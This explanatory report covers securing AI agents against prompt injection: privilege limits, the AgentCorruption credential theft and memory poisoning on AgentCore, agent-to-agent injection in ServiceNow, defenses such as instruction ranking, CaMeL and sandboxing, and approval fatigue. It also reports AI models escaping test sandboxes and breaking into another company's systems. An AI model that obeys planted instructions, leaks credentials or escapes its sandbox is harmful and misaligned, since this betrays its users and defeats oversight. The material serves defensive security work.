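A separate identity brings its own problem when people with different access share the agent. If a personnel agent can read every salary, an intern who can't open the payroll file may get the figures by asking the agent. This is the confused deputy again. A system can avoid it by checking the user, the agent and the task together:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

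The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it is in all of the sets. The intern's request fails because the intern has no right to see salaries, even though the agent does. The finance director's agent can't approve a payment while summarizing a page, because the task doesn't call for approving payments.

Companies usually enforce such limits with tokens. An identity server issues a token, and other services accept it in place of a password. The token can specify who is acting and on whose behalf, which service may accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The service checks these details at each request and refuses any request they don't allow, regardless of the model's output.

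For each email, the program around the invoice agent could obtain a token that allows reading one supplier's record for ten minutes. The program should choose the supplier by comparing the sender's address with the vendor file. If the model chose the supplier, the email's writer might be able to influence the choice. A criminal who forged a supplier's address could still expose that supplier's record, but not the other 1,999. A stolen token would also expire within ten minutes, while a permanent key can work for years if nobody notices the theft.

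Giving an agent a short-lived token doesn't make up for broad permissions. Changing an account number takes a moment, so a token that allows it is enough for fraud even if it expires in ten minutes.

### When one agent can reach the others

On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on AgentCore that shows the same weakness on a much larger scale. An outsider who could chat with one public agent could then reach every AgentCore agent in the same customer's account and region (a group of Amazon data centers).

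Each agent on AgentCore runs in its own virtual machine and has a role, which is the set of permissions attached to its identity. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. They asked it in the chat to retrieve its own temporary credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The credentials also worked outside the platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer without the agent.

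The damage then depended on the role. AWS's default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region instead of just the one agent. With it, the researchers could:

- list the other agents and download their source code
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public
- read users' private conversations
- retrieve the keys to connected services
- change other agents' long-term memory

The researchers altered other agents' memory so that those agents would consult a page the researchers controlled before every answer. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the altered memory remained. An employee would have kept talking to what looked like the company's usual agent. Cornelißen notes that the damage would have been limited to the first agent if that agent had used its own narrow role.

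Zenity and Amazon disagree about whether this is a flaw. Zenity announced it as "a Chain of AWS AgentCore Flaws", and the company's researchers blamed the platform because any tool that can send traffic out could have exposed the credentials. An AWS spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

Amazon had some basis for saying so. In November 2025, Unit 42 had reported to AWS a similar problem in a toolkit that helps developers set up AgentCore agents quickly. The toolkit automatically created roles that let one agent read or alter the memory of others and download their software. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing. Its security team told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system", meaning one in real use.

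But a warning protects only the customers who read it and replace the role. Zenity reported the broad role on January 12, 2026. AWS made the first step of the attack harder in February, but Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged on June 22. By September 29, AWS had narrowed the role so that an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. That change suggests that a narrower default had been practical from the start, whether or not the old one counts as a flaw.

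Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject. It announced a security product for AgentCore on December 2 (Zenity, 2025), about three weeks before it first reported the problem to AWS. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection for cloud agents. But AWS's own security team acknowledged that the toolkit's roles did not follow least privilege, so the main fact is not in dispute.

AgentCore's agents had their own identities with too many permissions, but an agent that borrows a user's identity can also be misused. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported such a problem in ServiceNow's software, which many companies use for support tickets and internal requests. Under the default settings, ServiceNow's agents could find and enlist one another. A user with few permissions could leave instructions in a record. When an employee with more permissions later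 had a harmless agent process that record, the agent could pass the work to a more powerful agent, which could then read or change data that the first user had no right to access.

The agents acted with the permissions of the employee who started them, not those of the person who wrote the instructions. Each agent might have looked acceptable on its own, since the first did only simple work and the second did not need to read the planted text directly. ServiceNow, like AWS, said the behavior was intended. It also clarified its documentation. Costello advised, among other things, separating agents into teams by duty, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text can't call one that changes important records.

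An inventory therefore has to include indirect access. If A*ᵢ* is the set of actions that agent *i* can take itself, the full set R*ᵢ* that a stranger might reach through it is:

R*ᵢ* = A*ᵢ* ∪ R*ⱼ* for every agent or tool *j* that *i* can call

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined. Since the same formula applies to each agent *j*, the defender must follow the calls until they lead to nothing new. The result is an upper limit, because an agent or tool further along may refuse a request. Tools need the same treatment as agents. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's code interpreters, which run code for agents, had their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could gain more by calling an interpreter whose role had them.

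Removing the invoice agent's permission to edit bank details is not enough if the agent can still send requests to a second agent that has that permission.

### How far documented attacks have gone

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks of this kind into a seven-stage kill chain, a security term for the sequence of steps an attacker follows. They studied 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. The table lists the access that a defender could remove at each stage.

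| Stage | What happens | Access to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | Sources that outsiders can write to |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training to refuse | None, since this happens inside the model |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for things it can use | Permission to list other systems and files |
| Persistence | The instructions survive the session | Permission to write to memory or shared documents |
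| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Lasting memory, or access to the open web |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | Permission to call other agents or send messages |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | The permission for that action |

An attack can skip stages. A stranger who asks for something the agent does every day, such as updating a bank account, may not have to overcome a refusal.

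Nine of the 36 attacks went through five stages, 13 went through four, 11 went through three, and the other three went through two. Attacks have become longer. None from 2023 reached four stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. Only two attacks let the attacker keep sending new instructions through the model itself. Eleven spread beyond where they started.

These numbers do not measure how often criminals attack companies. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. The number of stages is also a poor measure of the damage. Rehberger's 2024 attack on Anthropic's computer-use agent counts as only three stages, but it gave him control of the machine.

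The attacks' results are more useful for deciding what to remove. Data theft is a listed result of 20 of the 36 attacks. Cutting off external communication could in principle have stopped those, although some of the products were search tools that had to contact websites. In most of the other 16, the attacker did something that the lethal trifecta doesn't cover, such as running code or transferring money.

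In one demonstration from 2025, a calendar invitation caused Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and secretly stream video of the user. An assistant summarizing a calendar needs neither ability, so removing both during that task would have prevented this harm. Another demonstration, the Morris II worm, used an email that made an assistant copy the attacker's instructions into its outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. An assistant that could only save drafts would not have spread the worm automatically.

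In other cases, the product couldn't work without the dangerous permission. Freysa was an agent in a public game where players tried to talk it into transferring cryptocurrency, and in November 2024 one of them got it to hand over $47,000. A company whose agent has to pay people can't remove that access either, so it needs to limit each payment instead.

Brodt and colleagues rate least privilege as a way to limit an attack's spread on a device, not to stop the manipulation. They consider it a lot of work to introduce, because the version they assess changes the agent's tools at each step of a task, which requires rebuilding part of the system. Leaving a permission out when setting up the agent takes much less work. A company can do that first and reserve the more complicated version for agents whose tasks vary a lot.

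### Keeping the inventory current

A permission can become dangerous without anyone changing it. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the list of websites that the agent could contact included a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could buy the domain for $5 and receive customer data there.

Excessive access can also cause harm without an attacker. LeadDev discusses incidents at AWS involving its coding agent Kiro. Amazon blamed user error rather than the AI, saying the agent had broader permissions than its engineers expected. If so, an accurate list of those permissions would have revealed the problem beforehand.

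Software can do part of this checking. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reports that Amazon uses a system called Greenlight to examine its agents' access controls. Automated reasoning uses logical proof, so it can cover every combination of permissions that its rules describe, while a tester could try only some. People still have to write the rules, such as one saying that an agent that reads supplier email must never be able to change a bank account, directly or through another agent.

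## Keeping outside content from authorizing actions

Some agents need a dangerous permission to do their jobs. An agent that pays invoices has to read suppliers' emails and send money, so the company can't remove either ability. It can still try to prevent anything in an email from deciding where the money goes. Several defenses act after the agent has read something and before it acts on it. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the model's own judgment.

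### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) attributed many attacks to models' tendency to give an application's own instructions the same priority as text from strangers. OpenAI now trains its models to rank instructions by source. System messages, which can contain safety policies, rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

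The training rewards a model for obeying the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties with this. A model may fail a test because the instruction was too complicated, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. It may also learn to refuse nearly everything, which looks safe but makes it useless. The paper therefore uses very simple tasks. For example, a higher-ranked message permits only the answers "Yes" and "No", a lower-ranked message is written to elicit a different answer, and a short program checks the result.

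OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the effect on a small model, GPT-5 Mini. Its score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. The model became slightly less pleasant to use, and its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. OpenAI says resistance to injections in tool output also improved. That is the result a company worried about its supplier mailbox needs, but most of the scores OpenAI lists concern conflicts between the system, the developer and the user.

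OpenAI also trains the agent in its Atlas browser on attacks that another AI model found. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model to ignore such emails.

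Ranking works only if the model correctly identifies who is speaking, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style affected that judgment far more than the official tags did. The rule about conflicts also won't block a supplier's request to change a bank account if the company has told its agent to process supplier mail, because the request doesn't conflict with the agent's instructions. A scam may not even contain an instruction for the model to rank.

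### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter, often a smaller AI model, inspects text before the agent reads it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. Some systems keep the text and mark it as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre says marking can make an attack harder. He is warier of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

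According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, attackers can disguise instructions in ways that a small filtering model can't decode but the agent's larger model can. Using a filter as capable as the agent makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares these filters to the firewalls that protect badly written websites, which block known attacks but don't fix the website. OpenAI says filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which read like office correspondence.

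Published filters and similar defenses that did well against fixed lists of attacks mostly failed when testers adapted their attacks to them.

Output filters written as ordinary application code have a better record. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defense setups against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception was application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a company has to specify what such code looks for, which is possible for passwords that must never leave but not for every lie a supplier might tell.

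### Checking that an action fits the task

A defender can also ignore the text and examine the agent's proposed action. Xu and colleagues mention several designs that do this. Task Shield checks whether an action serves the user's task, IPIGuard checks how the agent's tool calls depend on one another, and AttriGuard tries to determine what caused a call.

Such a check could have stopped the resignation letter, because writing an out-of-office reply doesn't involve resigning. It would not have had to identify the planted email as an attack, which is an advantage over a filter.

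In scams, however, the harmful action usually does fit the task. A shopping agent is supposed to pay, and an agent that handles supplier mail may be supposed to update supplier records. In the long con, the harmful action looked like the next step of the procedure. Judging whether an action fits also requires a specific task to compare it with. OpenAI advises users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since almost any action would fit that.

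The judge is often another language model, and it can make the same mistake as the agent. In the AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire tests, Claude Code and Codex used a second AI system to approve commands, and the malicious program still ran.

### Enforcing rules in ordinary code

The remaining approach assumes that the model will be fooled and lets a conventional program make the final decision. The best-known example is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it looked like "an important advance" (Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*).

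CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. One plans the work without ever seeing outside content, while the other reads that content but can't use any tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email if it matches the order.

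1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. The program fetches the email, finds the order number and the amount, looks up the order, compares the two amounts, and pays if they agree.
2. A piece of conventional software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
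3. The interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which returns an order number and an amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels, so a total based on the email still counts as coming from the email.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs the company's rules. Each rule is a small piece of code that examines the tool, the details of the call and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

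Suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward the customer list. Even if the instruction fools the reading model, that model can only return an order number and an amount. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the program has no step that forwards anything. The email can still affect which planned steps run, because the program pays only if the amount in the email matches the order.

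An attacker can also leave the steps alone and corrupt the values they use. If the program takes the account number from the email, the criminal only has to write a different number. The labels and rules exist to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues write one such rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

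**AG** means "at every point, whatever path the program takes". A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. Under the rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

In the invoice example, this rule would force the program to take the account number from the company's own supplier file, as the company wants. But it would also block every payment whose amount came from the invoice. The company would have to pay the amount on the purchase order, or write a looser rule that accepts an invoice amount up to the value of the order. Someone has to work out these details for each kind of action.

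CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express requirements such as "every incident ticket must be closed or passed on before the agent finishes". Because the interpreter applies them while the program runs, a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole program before it starts. If the program breaks a rule, the extension shows the planning model how, so that the model can write a better one. The extension simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

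#### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how much CaMeL limits an agent's ability to complete tasks vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Later tests showed a substantial drop in task performance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents running on five models. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One of the researchers helped create CaMeL, so the group had no obvious reason to exaggerate these losses.

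Part of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it, while an ordinary agent looks at the output first and then decides what to do with it. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added an exact description of the output format to every tool. Companies would have to do the same, but only once for each tool.

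These figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading, because the researchers configured no security rules. If a company also adds rules that block certain payments or messages, its agent will complete fewer tasks, and how many fewer depends on the rules.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a less favorable result for CaMeL. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL for the test themselves, so 29 is probably lower than CaMeL can achieve. The number of completed tasks depends a lot on how carefully CaMeL is set up.

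The security benefit also varies by model. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attack scenarios on each model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks were too weak, since stronger ones have worked against every leading model. A company that uses CaMeL with a recent model therefore gets measurably less work done in return for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That can be worthwhile if the agent moves money, but may not be if it only drafts summaries.

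#### Where the protection has gaps

Separating planning from reading within each agent isn't enough when agents give one another work. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction, and another sent the message. All three agents ran CaMeL. The coordinator correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated this request as an instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

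Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system with several agents and a tool that returns untrusted content, some ordinary request will cause one agent to pass that content to another as part of an instruction. They assume only that users can ask agents to pass results along, which is the usual reason for having several agents.

The paper's remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. No attack in the paper's benchmark succeeded against this version. Task completion fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

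Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they decide where to click by looking at content that an attacker may control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for such agents that used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fake cookie banners and subtly altered images could still mislead it. Adding checks by other models raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent and did not reliably catch either type of attack.

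The interpreter can have bugs too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a bug in CaMeL's label tracking that could reveal secret information one bit at a time. Developers can find and correct an ordinary programming error like this, unlike a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

Labels also can't show whether a statement is true. If a clerk has entered a criminal's account number in the supplier file, CaMeL will treat the number as trusted and pay the criminal.

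### Action-authorization separation

In November 2026 Xu and colleagues proposed a simpler defense alongside their long con attack. Action-authorization separation (AAS) starts from a list of the company's sensitive operations. Before the agent performs one of these, it must pass three checks:

Allow(*a*) = SrcOK(*a*) ∧ Nec(*a*) ∧ Auth(*a*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so action *a* goes ahead only if all three conditions hold.

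- **Source (SrcOK):** the action comes from the user or a company rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it.
- **Necessity (Nec):** no safe way exists to reach the goal without the action.
- **Authorization (Auth):** the company's permission table allows whoever requested the action to perform it. The table refuses anything it doesn't list.

If a check fails, the agent takes a safe route to the goal, or reports that it is blocked if there isn't one.

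In one test, an agent used a fraudulent marketplace to connect two business systems. The marketplace then told the agent to load an additional package of rules. This request failed all three checks because it came from an outside website, the connection already worked, and the permission table did not allow the marketplace to change anything. According to Xu and colleagues, inspecting the package would not have revealed the problem, because the package was valid.

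The definitions still need some work. They allow a user to endorse an action that a website suggested, but the authorization check then looks up the website in the permission table instead of the user. Taken literally, the definitions would block the action even though the user endorsed it.

#### The results

Xu and colleagues tested AAS and four other defenses against the long con, using the same 56 simulated company environments and scoring as before. The other defenses were instruction ranking; CaMeL; StruQ, which separates instructions from retrieved facts; and verifiable credentials, which check names and identifiers against a trusted register.

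| Defense | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, Codex | Attack success, ZCode | Tasks completed, ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| Instruction ranking | 12.5% | 83.9% | 17.9% | 69.6% |
| Verifiable credentials | 17.9% | 92.9% | 12.5% | 91.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 83.9% | 14.3% | 94.6% |
| StruQ | 8.9% | 80.4% | 21.4% | 94.6% |
| AAS | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

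When a defense stops every attack and also increases the number of completed tasks, the most likely explanation is how the researchers built the test.

The agent could finish every task in the experiment without the harmful action, so the necessity check could reject the suspicious action every time without causing a task to fail. Real work sometimes requires sensitive actions, such as paying a new supplier or giving a contractor access, and the experiment doesn't show how often AAS would wrongly block them.

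The comparison with other defenses is even weaker, because Xu and colleagues implemented all of them as written instructions to the agent. For CaMeL, they instructed the model to treat outside content as untrusted and to use only trusted inputs for sensitive actions, but left out CaMeL's separate planning model and interpreter. Instruction ranking and StruQ normally require special training, which these agents did not receive for the test. The table therefore compares five sets of instructions and can't show that AAS is better than the real CaMeL.

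AAS was also only a set of instructions. The agent received the list of sensitive operations and the permission table as text and applied the three checks itself, so the tested version relies on the judgment of the same model that the attacker is trying to deceive. Xu and colleagues did not adapt their attack to AAS, so nobody knows whether a website could persuade the agent that a check had been passed. Even against the unadapted attack, zero successes in 56 environments is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5 percent.

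The experiment does support the idea that asking who authorized an action works better against this scam than asking whether the page looks suspicious. Companies can apply that idea more safely than the researchers did. An ordinary program can look up a permission table, and labels like CaMeL's can record whether a request came from the user or a website. Only the action's necessity is hard to check in code, because that requires understanding the task. A company could leave that question to the model and still refuse any action that fails the other two checks.

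### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both think that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. David C argues that filters, markings and special training all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a language model, which doesn't make one. He tells companies to assume that no product will remove the remaining risk, and to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" it. He writes that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use of a language model.

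Mick McNeil, the head of the vendor Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

The designers of systems like CaMeL reply that a company can limit the damage without fixing the model. David C recommends the same thing and cites the CaMeL paper. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A supplier may submit an invoice or request a change of bank account but may not approve either, so an agent that has just read the supplier's email may not approve them either. OpenAI similarly looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, because an attack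 needs both.

The main disagreement is about which jobs companies should give to agents before the underlying flaw is fixed. The Decoder argues that until then, it is hard to justify using them for banking or confidential documents. This is too strict for an agent that can pay only approved suppliers, into accounts on file, up to the value of an order. At worst, a fooled model could pay a genuine supplier too early or for the wrong order. The objection is much harder to answer for a general browser agent logged in to a bank. Its user may ask for anything, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and most of the protection again depends on the model's judgment.

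### What vendors provide

OpenAI combines most of these approaches. It trains its models to rank instructions and resist known attacks, and its agents ask for confirmation before some important actions, such as a purchase. In case the model is fooled anyway, Safe Url is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in Atlas and searches in ChatGPT's research tool.

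Like CaMeL, Safe Url checks where information is going instead of whether a page's content is false, but it covers a much narrower danger. OpenAI says it aims to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web addresses the agent opens. It does not guarantee that a page's content is accurate or free of harmful instructions, and it would not stop an agent from paying a fake shop.

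In October 2026, Microsoft announced security tools that monitor agents as possible insider threats, including one called Guardian Agent (Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*). The approval modes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which failed in the Friendly Fire tests, let an AI system decide whether to approve an action.

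A company that buys an agent should therefore ask the vendor which protections would still work if the model treated everything an attacker wrote as true. For payments, the company will probably have to build that protection itself, because a general-purpose product doesn't include a list of the company's suppliers and their bank accounts. The check belongs in the program that sends the money, which can reject an unknown account number regardless of what the agent has read.

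## Sandboxes, human approval and payment limits

A program that checks account numbers can stop a bad payment, but it can't stop malware that a fooled agent has already started, because the malware can use the computer directly without going through the company's payment tool. A sandbox limits what the malware can do on the computer.

### What a sandbox has to isolate

Coding agents normally run with all the permissions of the employee who started them. The agent's own software can inspect each command before running it, but it can't monitor or control what the resulting program does next. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they also apply to any programs that the first one starts. Many products sandbox only the agent's command-line tool, not extensions or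 other parts, so a buyer should ask which parts the sandbox covers.

A sandbox should first restrict the agent's access to files. An agent that works on a project needs to write in that project's folder but rarely anywhere else. Some files outside that folder run automatically, for example when the employee next opens a command window, so an agent that can change them can get code to run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA also advises blocking the agent from reading other folders unless the task requires it.

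Real credentials should also stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for a separate program that Anthropic runs. When the agent sends code to GitHub, that program checks that the code is going to the permitted place, then adds the real GitHub token. Malware in the sandbox might misuse the connection, but it can't steal the GitHub token.

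Limits on file access and limits on outgoing connections depend on each other. If an agent can contact any server, it can send out any secrets it can read. If its connections are limited but it can change files outside the sandbox, it may be able to escape and then contact any server. Blocking outgoing connections also prevents malware from downloading more software or receiving commands from an attacker.

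*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how NVIDIA's security testers attacked agents inside companies. Strict network limits forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable than controlling the machine directly. They still obtained some credentials because the agents revealed them in the chat. Network limits are therefore no substitute for keeping secrets away from the agent, as the keys that coding agents leaked through GitHub also showed.

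#### Laptop, container or virtual machine

Companies can isolate the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, to different degrees. A container gives a program its own set of files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let malware take over the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the malware would also have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

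| Where the agent runs | What malware can reach | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop, no sandbox | Everything the employee can reach, including saved logins and the company network | No setup |
| Container | The files, credentials and connections inside it, or the whole host if the kernel has a usable flaw | Starts quickly, but someone has to configure access for new tools |
| Disposable virtual machine | The files, credentials and connections inside it, unless the virtualization software has a usable flaw | Needs similar configuration, uses more memory, and starts empty each time |

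NVIDIA says the extra computing power a virtual machine needs is often modest compared with what the model needs. Configuration takes more effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

A company should delete the machine after each task or rebuild it on a schedule, such as weekly. Otherwise, credentials and code from earlier projects build up on it and make it more valuable to an attacker.

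The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 has drawn attention to disposable virtual machines. The attackers compromised two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. They also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal advises never running unvetted code on a work computer. A disposable virtual machine would be a much safer place than a work laptop to open a stranger's coding exercise. But Segal's claim that it "costs nothing and removes the entire attack" is too strong, because a virtual machine takes time to set up and malware inside it can still use any company credentials it finds there.

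Sandboxes can fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several AI models that got out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape and then broke into another company's systems. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake. No outsider had manipulated these models. At least some were working on hacking exercises, so an office agent is less likely to attempt an escape. A connection left open by mistake is the more ordinary danger, and a company can check for one by trying to contact a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before giving the agent any work.

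A reasonable policy is to use a container for the company's own code and a disposable virtual machine for code from strangers.

### Packages and instruction files

A coding agent still has to bring packages into the sandbox, and some of that code will end up in the company's products. NVIDIA's testers recommend allowing installations only from package libraries the company has validated. For example, a company can keep an internal library of packages it has checked. Such a restriction would probably have stopped agents from installing code through the unclaimed references in llms.txt files.

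Companies can also make the package manager wait before it installs a new release. Willison (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, explains that this gives other people a few days to notice if an attacker has tampered with the release. Datadog Security Labs gives seven days as an example setting for npm and similar tools, and notes that malicious versions of the package Axios were discovered about three hours after their release. The unauthorized version of Cline was available for about eight hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it.

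Critics quoted by Socket, a software security company, call the waiting period security theater because a patient attacker can wait too. They are right about malware designed to stay hidden, but many real attacks have relied on the few hours before they were discovered. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. Some package managers let it exempt packages it trusts.

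NVIDIA is stricter about instruction files and the agent's settings. It says the agent should never be able to change them, even with the user's approval, and that anyone who wants a change should edit the file directly. This rule would have blocked the settings changes in the AGENTS.md case, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reading a planted file.

### When a person should approve

A sandbox can't contain an action that has to take effect outside it, such as releasing software, deleting customer records or paying a supplier. A company can require a person to approve these actions, but this works only if that person reads the requests.

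#### How people handle frequent prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

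None of the testers' own projects were at stake in the test environment, so employees might be more careful. Anthropic also used the experiment to promote an automated alternative. But researchers without a product to sell have found similar habits.

In a survey of 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), about 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

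Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behavior, so the true figures could be worse. The surveys give little reason to expect that warning staff about incidents will solve the problem.

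The workload helps explain these habits. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, the employee spends 100 minutes on approvals. Many people will save time by reading less. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, 200 prompts take less than half an hour, but the employee hardly has time to compare an account number with the one on file.

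Yan's 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6 percent of these. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, so not every approval was a mistake. But about a third allowed the agent to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently delete an old timesheet.

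Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but blocked even fewer of the unrequested actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, participants chose to have the agent ask each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. A company should therefore not leave these rules to each employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

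#### Fewer and better requests

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would be expensive, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, since an attacker could delete them to hide. Paying a new account or giving somebody access to a system should require approval for the same reasons, but running tests inside a sandbox should not.

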